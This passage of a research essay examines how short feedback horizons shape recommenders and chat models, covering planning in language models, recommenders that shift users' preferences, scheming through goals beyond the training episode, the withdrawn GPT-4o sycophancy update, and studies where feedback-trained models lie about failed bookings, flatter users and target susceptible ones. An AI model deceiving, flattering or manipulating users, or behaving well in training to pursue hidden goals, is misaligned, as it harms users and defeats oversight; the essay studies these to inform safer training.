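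| More audio ads (Pandora) | The habit of listening | Grew for 12 to 15 months | Less listening, but probably more ad revenue |
| More notifications (Facebook) | Attention to notifications | Within a year | Less time spent |
| Weaker clickbait penalties (Facebook) | Trust in the feed | Between one month and two years | Lower activity |
| Less relevant results (Bing) | Trust in the search engine | Gradually | Fewer return visits |

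The delay seems to depend on how easily people notice the change. People using a search engine find out whether an ad was any good when they click it. Goli and colleagues suggest that listeners need time to notice a subtle change in the number of ads, and then more time to change their habits.

Google loses revenue if people stop clicking on ads, so it had a commercial reason to reverse course. At Pandora, most of the harm fell on listeners, and even a 21-month experiment gave the company little financial reason to play fewer ads. Measuring results over a longer period corrects a company's mistakes about its own interests, but it helps users much less when a worse product remains profitable or the harm never makes them leave. For instance, if the sleep campaign made people sleep less, it would still look like a success in the usage figures.

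### Which results companies publish

Nearly all of these experiments needed a platform's cooperation, and platforms choose what to release. Pandora allowed its results to be published on condition that the researchers didn't discuss the policy implications for the company, so readers have to work out for themselves whether running more ads was profitable. Reiley entered the trial in a public registry two years after it ended (*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Advertising*, 2018). Outsiders can use a registration to check whether researchers reported everything they had planned to measure, but only if it was made before the trial began.

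Selective publication could bias the record in either direction. The workshop participants thought published work exaggerates how often effects reverse, because reversals make better stories. Many of the famous reversals also reflect well on the company, since they show that treating users well turned out to be good business. A company has much less reason to announce that it made its product worse and profited for years. The result on Facebook's clickbait penalties became public through internal documents and a journalist's book rather than a company announcement.

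Sigerson and colleagues call for a systematic catalogue of how effects change over time, and say that little such evidence is public. They suggest that chatbots may have the same problem when developers adjust a model based on short tests, but none of the reversals they list involves a chatbot.

Academics can run some experiments without a platform's permission. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social media advertising loads as prices*, recruited 1,810 Facebook users to install a browser extension that could hide nearly all of their ads. They argue that users are more sensitive to monetary prices than to the number of ads, which would help explain why so many platforms choose advertising. Researchers who work this way can publish whatever they find, but with so few participants they would struggle to detect a 2 percent loss like the one at Pandora.

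## How systems trained on immediate reward come to act on the future

Experiments lasting months can show a company what its ranking does to users, but a ranker trained on clicks receives none of those results. A system trained on immediate reward can still come to act on the future in at least four ways. A model can prepare internally for its later outputs. A selection process can favour the versions of a system that invest in later reward. A recommender can change the people whose behaviour it will learn from next. And a model trained on short tasks may learn aims that extend beyond those tasks.

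### Preparation inside the model

At each position in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and uses it to predict the next token. At later positions, the model can also use the hidden states from earlier ones. Training measures the error of each prediction, called the loss, and adjusts the model to reduce the total loss.

The loss at position 20 depends partly on what the model computed at position 5, so training adjusts the computation at position 5 to help with the prediction at position 20. If ℓᵢ is the loss at position i and the text has n positions, training adjusts the computation at position i to reduce

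ℓᵢ + ℓᵢ₊₁ + … + ℓₙ

and not just ℓᵢ. The feedback horizon is still one token, because each prediction gets its score at once and has no effect on later scores. But the optimization horizon reaches to the end of the text.

This gives the model an incentive to compute things early that will be useful for later predictions. It has no incentive to make those predictions easier by steering the text towards something simpler, because the training text is already written.

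To study whether language models plan ahead, Wu and colleagues (2024) used "myopic training", which lets later positions read earlier hidden states but stops the later losses from adjusting the computation that produced those states. Earlier states can then help later predictions only if what is useful for the next token happens to be useful later too. The researchers call this accidental help breadcrumbs, and they call preparation that serves only later tokens pre-caching.

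Their artificial task makes pre-caching necessary. The model receives a random number x at each position. With probability p, the right answer is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it is the current x. A two-layer model can compute each sine in its first layer when the number arrives, then add up ten of them in its second layer when the answer is a sum. When p is 1 percent, a given sine has a 90 percent chance of never being used. The ordinary model still learned to compute the sines in advance. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

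On ordinary text, preparation made much less difference. A small GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic model gave the correct token about 11 percent less probability on average. A model that couldn't use earlier hidden states had a loss of 5.33. Breadcrumbs alone therefore provided about 94 percent of the benefit of reading those states.

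The gap was wider in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues began those runs from models that had already had ordinary training, so the gap may be wider partly because preparation is hard to unlearn.

Even tiny models can benefit from preparing for later tokens. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained such models on children's stories and found a loss of 3.29 with myopic training, against 2.53 with ordinary training. On average, the myopic models gave the correct token less than half as much probability. They represented grammar about as well as the ordinary models, so the preparation probably helped the ordinary models track broader properties of a story, such as how far along it is.

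Rofin and colleagues also describe how a model can come to compute things before it needs them without any signal from later losses. When training strengthens a computation that helps at one position, the model performs it at other positions too, because it uses the same parameters at all of them. In a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, they found information about squares that had no bearing on the next move. This information was less accurate than the model's information about relevant squares, but better than chance. Both parameter sharing and pre-caching contributed to its presence.

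### Planning a rhyme

Researchers can often predict a model's later tokens from its current hidden state. The model may be planning, or the predictions may rely on breadcrumbs, which are features it computes to predict the next token that also help predict later ones. Rofin and colleagues found support for the breadcrumbs explanation in Gemma 2, a Google model. The parts of its hidden state that mainly affected later tokens were less useful for predicting those tokens than the parts that mainly affected the next token.

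A better test is to change the supposed plan and see whether the text changes. Anthropic did this with its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in a 2025 study published on the Transformer Circuits Thread. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that the model represented "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before it wrote any of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". They also inserted a representation of "rabbit" or "green" at the line break of 25 other poems, and in 70 percent of cases the model ended the line with that word.

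The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some plans.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for saying that a language model plans. The model's representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, and must also influence the words before it. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", the model has to anticipate "accountant". The largest model usually managed this, while the smallest ones always wrote "a". When they suppressed the representation of "accountant", models that had succeeded did worse.

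Rhyming couplets were harder. The researchers replaced the models' representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't set it up any better than the original words did.

Other models also differ from Claude. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied three families of open models and found that the hidden state at the line break contained information about the rhyme in the larger ones. They then replaced that hidden state with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63 percent of completions, though this estimate comes from only five pairs of poems. The replacement had almost no effect in any other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice the size of the Gemma model, because those models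 used the rhyming word itself when producing the rhyme. Ma and Rui note that *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), which used a different method, also found that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters rely on the rhyming word.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why next-token training may produce so little planning. Even if a model fails to anticipate "accountant", the training text supplies the "an", so the failure doesn't make the following words harder to predict. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own writing has to continue from whatever it wrote, so this training may encourage planning more. Claude 3.5 Haiku had further training after the next-token stage, so its planning may not come from next-token training alone.

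In these experiments, the behavioural horizon is longer than one token but short. In Ma and Rui's couplets, for example, the rhyming word comes about eight tokens after the line break. The models are small or old by current standards, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size.

### Selection among learners

A system whose own training counts only immediate reward can also come to give up some of that reward for more later. In the prisoner's dilemma that Krueger and colleagues used, an agent's reward depends on its current action and its previous one.

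| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

An agent that always defects earns −½ at every step, while one that always cooperates earns 0.

The outer selection loop compares the agents' latest rewards, so after a few steps it replaces steady defectors with copies of steady cooperators. Those rewards partly reflect the agents' earlier actions, whose delayed effects their own training ignores. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive like this *hidden* when a learner behaves as if it didn't exist, and *revealed* when a change in the training method leads the learner to act on it.

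Cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every step, which is harder to explain. If one of five cooperators switches to defecting, it earns ½, so the loop copies it over another agent. On the next step the copy also earns ½, but the original earns −½ because of its earlier defection. One step later both earn −½, less than the remaining cooperators, so the loop begins to replace them before defection can spread.

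Krueger and colleagues also found that some agents cooperated without an outer loop when trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. If cooperating and defecting were equally common as the previous action, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −½. But an agent that usually repeats its previous action mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −½, so cooperating can look just as good as defecting. With a discount factor of 0, 10 of 30 agents kept cooperating most of the time. The researchers had chosen starting conditions that made this possible, so the result doesn't show how common the error is.

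None of these agents planned ahead. In the experiments with an outer loop, an agent's whole policy was a single number, its probability of defecting, so the agent could not make forecasts. An agent can therefore give up reward now for more reward later without computing anything about the future.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates still loses half a point, but the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. Cooperating no longer gives a learner an advantage over the others, so selection stops favouring it. In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping cut cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was populations of ten with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

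In a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article, seeing an article made users more interested in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. The recommender was trained only to predict clicks. When the researchers added an outer loop that favoured the most accurate of 20 recommenders, accuracy rose, but the audience and its interests also changed faster. Context swapping made no significant difference to these changes. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit this environment, because its copies develop different audiences and a recommender that suits one may not suit another.

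A company does something similar when it tests several versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the best figures after three months. Each version may be learning only from clicks, but the company's choice depends on what happened to the users over those months. This selection is probably much weaker than in the simulation, because a company compares fewer versions less often. Still, a discount factor of 0 in the training code doesn't guarantee that the whole process is short-sighted.

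### Changing the users it learns from

The audience in that simulation changed even without an outer loop, because the researchers had built in the effect of recommendations on users. A recommender can influence people without being rewarded for it.

As an invented example, suppose a user clicks on 30 percent of cooking videos and 29 percent of political ones, and each political video they see raises the second figure by two percentage points. A recommender that maximizes the next click keeps showing cooking videos and gets an average of 3 clicks from ten videos. A recommender that maximizes total clicks over all ten shows only political videos. The chance of a click rises from 29 percent on the first video to 47 percent on the tenth, for an average total of 3.8 clicks. Only the second objective creates an incentive to change what the user clicks on.

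If the figure for politics starts at 31 percent, both recommenders show ten political videos, and the user ends up equally keen on politics with either one. For the first recommender, this is a side effect. Training on immediate reward removes the incentive to change people, but a system trained this way can still change them.

A single chance recommendation can also have a lasting effect. In the original example, one political video shown by chance raises the figure from 29 to 31 percent. Once the recommender has retrained on the user's new behaviour, it switches to politics.

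Luo and colleagues give a similar explanation for why the sleep campaign increased late-night viewing, but theirs doesn't require the user's tastes to change. A recommender that underestimates someone's interest in celebrities rarely shows them celebrity videos, so it collects little evidence of its mistake. If updating the system is costly, that evidence may not be enough to trigger a change. The bedtime reminders provided the additional evidence needed.

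*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) models an online shop that regularly retrains its recommender on customers' purchases. Individual customers began to buy a wider range of products, but with most types of recommender, the shop's total sales became concentrated on fewer products. The repeated retraining caused this concentration without any planning.

All three horizons can be short in such a loop. The ranker gets immediate feedback, optimizes for the next click and computes nothing about next month, but its effects last beyond that click.

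A recommender rewarded over a longer period has an incentive to change its users. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender to maximize long-term engagement from simulated users. It consistently polarized them with its early recommendations so that later ones matching their new views would succeed more often.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues scored the recommendations of such a system by three sets of preferences. They then trained another recommender with a penalty for shifting users' preferences in unwanted ways. The users were again simulated, and higher scores are better.

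| Preferences used for scoring | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences after the recommender has influenced them | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences users would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender without the penalty looks better when judged only by users whose preferences it has changed. Its recommendations had slightly negative value by those users' original preferences. A survey of current users would therefore be misleading, because they would answer only after the recommender had influenced them.

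These simulations assume that recommendations change preferences, so they can't show how easily real tastes change, but they do show that the incentive to change them comes from the length of the optimization horizon. A platform that lengthens this horizon to account for its users' future also gives its recommender an incentive to influence that future.

### Goals that reach beyond the episode

More worryingly, a model trained in short episodes might acquire goals that extend beyond them. It would then try to bring about results that had never affected its reward. It might also behave well in training so that it could pursue those goals after release, which safety researchers call scheming.

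Immediate rewards can encourage a model to consider the distant future if they are based on forecasts. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made this objection to myopic training in 2020. Suppose a model adds features to an app, and a manager immediately scores each one by how many users it is likely to attract over the next year, which ends the episode. To do well on new kinds of feature, the model may have to learn to forecast user numbers itself and choose features accordingly. It would then be considering outcomes a year ahead, even though training optimizes over only one step. The MONA method relies on overseers' forecasts of this kind.

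A model that forecasts user numbers may be aiming only for a high score from the manager, rather than for more users. The two aims lead to the same choices as long as the manager judges well. But if the manager would overrate a flashy, useless feature, only a model aiming for the score would build it.

Long-term goals could also come from the text a model learns from. People write about careers, revenge and saving for retirement, and a model that can imitate a person with long-term plans might keep some of that person's aims. Another argument is that a model might learn "sell as much as possible" before it learns "sell as much as possible before midnight", because a goal without a time limit is simpler. But a goal that is shorter in English may not be easier to learn in training. A model whose episodes always end at midnight might also learn useful sales habits without learning any goal.

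The opposing view is that training on immediate reward selects against long-term goals, because pursuing them sometimes reduces that reward. A model that cares about the next episode would not press a button that raises reward now but lowers it by more later, so it would get less reward in the current episode than a model that doesn't care. Over many episodes, training should weaken the long-term goal.

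This argument is convincing where training contains many such choices. If it contains none, both models earn the same reward and training favours neither. A model with a long-term goal could also press the button to keep training from changing that goal. The goal would then lead to high reward, and training might even strengthen it. This would require the model to have already developed a long-term goal and a good understanding of its own training.

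The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in the report *Scheming AIs* that developers will often want AI systems to have long-term aims. A company may want a system that makes it as profitable as possible within a year. Even safety training can encourage such aims. A developer who trains a model in short conversations to refuse to help with a bomb wants it to refuse even if the bomb wouldn't go off for ten years. Carlsmith expects training for long-term results to make goals that extend beyond the episode more likely, whether episodes are long or short.

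But long-term work doesn't always require a model with long-term goals. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. An AI system suggests one step at a time and seeks only the immediate reward for each suggestion. If the person can recognize a good step but can't come up with one, the system's best way to earn reward is to suggest steps that lead to the billion dollars.

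This depends on the person's judgement. If a bad plan can fool them, the system will learn to produce plans that look good but fail. Carlsmith considers this less dangerous than a system that plans to take power, but he acknowledges that some important tasks may be too hard for people to check, and that developers may not have enough control over a model's goals to keep them short-term. He is also concerned that someone could fairly easily turn a powerful system with short-term goals into one with long-term goals.

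### Skill on longer tasks

It is easier to test whether skills carry over from short tasks to long ones than whether goals do. One reason to expect skills to carry over is that people complete long projects largely through short pieces of thinking, such as comparing two plans or noticing that one has failed. A model that learned to think this way on short tasks could do the same for a question about next year. It may also have learned how slow processes unfold from its training text, even though it learned one token at a time.

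The experiments of 2025 and 2026 only partly support this idea. Fu and colleagues' mathematics results suggest that frequent feedback can build skill on a long problem, at least when it measures progress towards the right solution. But the tool-choosing models that Wu, Wang and Yao trained with a discount factor of 0 mostly kept choosing one step at a time.

Hanna and Ameisen found that planning ability developed task by task. The same model that anticipated "accountant" in order to write "an" did little to prepare for the end of a rhyming line. It used different mechanisms for the two tasks, and the researchers think models first learn to plan on the tasks that are common in training and matter most for reducing the loss. If so, a model that succeeds on short planning tasks may still fail on longer ones.

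The task also affects how far ahead a model computes. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's early computation reveals about the tokens it will write later. On one artificial language task, the early computation mostly contained information about the next few tokens. On a path-finding task, where the right first step depends on the destination, it contained much more information about distant tokens. Next-token training produced both results, so the training objective alone doesn't determine how far ahead a model computes.

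These experiments measure what models can do, not what they would pursue. To find out whether a model has a goal beyond the episode, researchers would have to offer it a result after the episode in exchange for some of its current reward, without letting it recognize the offer as a test. A skilled planner without such a goal would keep the reward, while a model with the goal might accept the trade even if it planned too poorly to benefit.

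## Chat models rated one reply at a time

Next-token training produces a model that can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it on examples of good replies and then using reinforcement learning, which needs a numerical reward for each reply. Part of that reward usually comes from people's opinions of single replies.

### From an opinion to a reward

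In the standard method, a person reads two replies to the same message and chooses the better one. A model writes far more replies during training than people could ever compare, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices. It gives every reply a score. If two replies have scores a and b, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

1/(1 + e^(b − a))

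If people choose one reply over another three times out of four, the reward model should end up scoring it about 1.1 points higher. The chat model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

A user who gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single reply without comparing it with another. Developers can train a reward model to predict these ratings, or adjust the chat model directly towards replies that people liked and away from those they disliked.

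Developers now also use training data generated from written rules for a model's behaviour, but human feedback still plays a central part, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

Suppose a tenant asks how to get a deposit back from a landlord. One reply gives a confident legal argument, and another asks to see the contract first. The tenant can tell immediately whether a reply is clear, polite and encouraging, but can't yet know whether the argument is legally sound or whether the landlord will pay. A paid annotator who compares the two replies will never find out. The rater gives feedback right after reading the reply, so the reward stays the same even if the tenant loses the deposit by following the advice.

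Rating one reply at a time does no harm when the rater can see everything that matters. Someone who asks for a funny birthday poem knows immediately whether it's funny.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. In the first, it blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gives a more detailed explanation. Sycophancy here means excessive agreement or flattery.

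The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback from users, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's existing reward signals, which covered qualities such as correctness and safety. OpenAI later concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

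An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the candid reply, but adding the thumbs signal at more than two-thirds of the main signal's weight makes training favour the flattering one.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

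The update had reached everyone by Friday 25 April. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

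In its first account, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but didn't explain how it would measure that satisfaction. In the second, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give hands-on testing more weight, and block a launch over problems like this one even if the A/B tests looked good.

In its second account, OpenAI wrote that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, and it didn't mention short-term feedback as a cause. The timing supports the explanation about ratings, because the flattery didn't take months to become visible. Testers sensed a problem before the release, and OpenAI recognized it within days. Any harm from the flattery, for example to someone who quit a job on the model's encouragement, could take much longer to appear. People may also enjoy flattery in their first few chats and tire of it later,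 which would fit OpenAI's first explanation, but the company published no figures that would show this.

### Training on simulated users

At OpenAI, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one signal among many. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested user feedback as the only reward, starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones.

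The researchers created four kinds of conversation, and harmful behaviour developed in all of them within a few rounds of training:

- Some users wanted approval for a harmful habit, such as drug use. The model learned to encourage them.
- Some asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk them out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened.
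- Some weren't sure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the model learned to leave out the risks.
- Some asked political questions that revealed their own views. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme those views were.

Not everyone with a drug problem wants a chatbot to encourage it, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first test with users of whom only some would reward harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up 2 percent of the total, the model learned to recognize them from background details in their descriptions. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible.

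A developer could easily miss such a problem, because 98 percent of users would have nothing to complain about. The model trained with a group of users of whom 2 percent were susceptible scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about the booking but did more to put users off their trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

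These results show what can happen when a model is trained on flawed ratings, but not how often real people give such ratings. The study includes users who try something harmful and then rate the model more highly, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. The main model was also small, though larger models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

### Flattering advice

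Real people also tend to prefer replies that take their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, approved of what a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had decided against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

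The Decoder describes someone who hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that approved or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those who received approval felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the replies about 9 percent higher and were 13 percent more willing to use the model again.

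When participants wrote to the other person in a conflict, 75 percent of those who had received disapproval from a chat model apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received approval. Participants often described the flattering models as objective or fair, so many of them probably didn't realize they were being flattered.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral model in their experiments, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect people disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. They also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether their relationships suffered.

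The researchers also did not establish who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, they deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts. In two other experiments, participants imagined themselves in the place of someone Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong. Flattery reduced their willingness to make amends by 21 to 28 percent, compared with 10 percent in the real conflicts.

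### Ratings after something goes wrong

Sharma and colleagues looked for similar problems in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two of the researchers worked at the company. The team used software to search 1.5 million conversations, without reading them directly, for any that might lead users to believe something false, let the model make moral judgements for them, or hand over decisions that depend on their own values. The researchers call this disempowerment potential. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

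The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. All three kinds of risky conversation had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

A smaller group showed signs that the harm had happened. Some users regretted sending a personal message that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Conversations in which users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its moral judgements in this way received far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average, but those in which users had come to believe something false received more. Some of these users had acted on their new beliefs, for example by ending relationships, and most still held them.

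This comes close to a natural test of hindsight. Users who learned that the model had led them astray gave lower ratings, while those who didn't learn this remained satisfied. The test is imperfect because the software often identified harmful actions by the user's regret, which makes low ratings likely. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, with no alternative reply for comparison.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a reward model favours disempowering replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to invite such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and selected the answer the reward model scored highest. If the reward model favoured disempowering replies, their share of the selected answers would have risen as the number of answers to select from grew, but it barely changed.

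That reward model was trained to score replies for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may explain why its scores didn't reflect the users' preference. Even so, it didn't make disempowering replies noticeably rarer.

### Weeks of use

Longer trials can show whether people's opinions of a chatbot change as they get to know it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal computation to make it, to different degrees, either warm and eager for a relationship or cold and formal.

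After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because the warm versions had become less appealing and the cold ones more appealing. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will like warm behaviour in the long run.

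The early ratings overstated the advantage of warmth by nearly a factor of three, but the version rated higher early on was still the one people preferred after a month. At the rate the gap was closing, it would have disappeared after about a dozen more conversations, but the trial ended too early to show whether it did.

The warm versions also made participants sadder when conversations ended, and this effect grew over the four weeks. They didn't measurably improve emotional or social health, and participants didn't find them more helpful than the cold versions. Kirk and colleagues classified 23 percent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less.

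Flattery kept its appeal better than warmth did. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. People given the flattering version consistently found it more helpful than the other groups found theirs, and felt increasingly understood by it.

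People who used the flattering version were less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people, and their emotional wellbeing was no different. The effect is small, and satisfaction with social life wasn't one of the study's main measures. But a dislike of criticism can't explain it, because the comparison was with a neutral model.

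In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which. Of these, 54.6 percent chose the flattering version, mainly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than other participants to say that their chosen version gave the most useful advice.

Other trials have found few lasting effects, good or bad. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with a chatbot for 20 minutes about health, careers and relationships, and afterwards reported following its advice. Sharma and colleagues note that this experiment found no long-term benefit to wellbeing. Many people might reasonably give such advice a thumbs-up at the time.

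In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Changes in how close they felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on whether it adapted its replies to them. A rating of one reply can't capture such changes.

*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned conditions made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

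Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour towards users. Scores rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was still less warm than the version participants found most engaging, but newer models were closer to it. Training on immediate approval would produce this trend, although developers may also choose a warm style for other reasons.

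In the rated Claude conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The models may have changed, different kinds of people may have given ratings, or people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Neither set of measurements includes models released in 2026.

### What a later rating would catch

A longer feedback horizon helps only if users eventually learn something that changes their opinion. The middle column of the table is a judgement, because none of these studies asked people to rate the same reply again once they knew the outcome.

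| Harm | Would the same user rate it lower later? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports a booking that failed | Yes, once they try to travel | The simulated users couldn't see the error (Williams and colleagues) |
| A message the model wrote backfires | Often | Low ratings where users expressed regret (Sharma and colleagues) |
| A warm manner becomes tiresome | Partly | Its advantage fell from 11 points to 4 (Kirk and colleagues) |
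| Flattery makes an apology less likely | Probably not | Flattery stayed popular for three weeks (Ibrahim and colleagues) |
| The user adopts a false belief | Usually not | Ratings were above average (Sharma and colleagues) |
| Social life becomes less satisfying | Not unless they make the connection | Satisfaction fell while ratings of the chatbot stayed high (Ibrahim and colleagues) |

The short horizon is the main cause of the false booking and the message that backfires, because events soon reveal the mistake. It contributes much less to flattery. If a chatbot talks someone out of apologizing, that person may lose a friend and decide that the friend was unreasonable. Asked for a rating six months later, they might rate the advice even higher.

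When a reply flatters the user, a different rater would help more than a later rating, because the person asking for advice is badly placed to notice flattery, at the time or later. Reddit readers could tell that the person with the rubbish was in the wrong without waiting to see what happened, and OpenAI's testers sensed a problem before the update was released.

Even a better-placed rater couldn't detect a gradual change in someone's friendships from a single reply. To detect one, developers would have to ask people about their lives as well as about the chatbot, and compare users of different versions, as the longer trials did.

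For the GPT-4o update, the evidence points more to who rated the replies and what they rewarded than to how soon they rated them. The early timing probably contributed too, since even OpenAI's A/B test measured only early reactions.

### Ratings and clicks

A thumbs-up is more like a survey answer than a click, because the user is expressing a judgement. On Twitter, ranking posts by users' stated preferences removed most of the anger that engagement ranking had added. Ratings should similarly discourage a chat model from writing replies that hold people's attention but annoy them. OpenAI found thumbs ratings useful for this sort of reason, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

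But Twitter users were judging other people's posts, while someone who asks for personal advice is judging a reply about themselves. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of social media, a user's reflective judgement is assumed to be correct. In the flattery experiments, however, people gave considered opinions that were mistaken.

A chat model also has more freedom to exploit such mistakes, because it can write a new reply to suit each user, while a feed can show only posts that somebody has written. In the simulations, this allowed the chat model to treat 2 percent of users differently from everyone else.

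OpenAI's A/B tests measure how much people use a new model as well as how they rate it. Engagement can therefore affect which model the company releases even if training never rewards engagement, much as an outer loop that selects among agents can favour behaviour that their own training doesn't reward. Flattery is likely to do well on both measures, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering replies more highly and were more willing to use the model again.

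## Rewarding outcomes that arrive later

Companies, recommender platforms and AI developers have all tried to correct short-sighted behaviour by holding back some of the reward until more of the results are known. A traveller who discovered at the airport that a chat model never made the promised booking would probably give it a low rating if asked after the trip rather than before it.

### Pay that depends on later results

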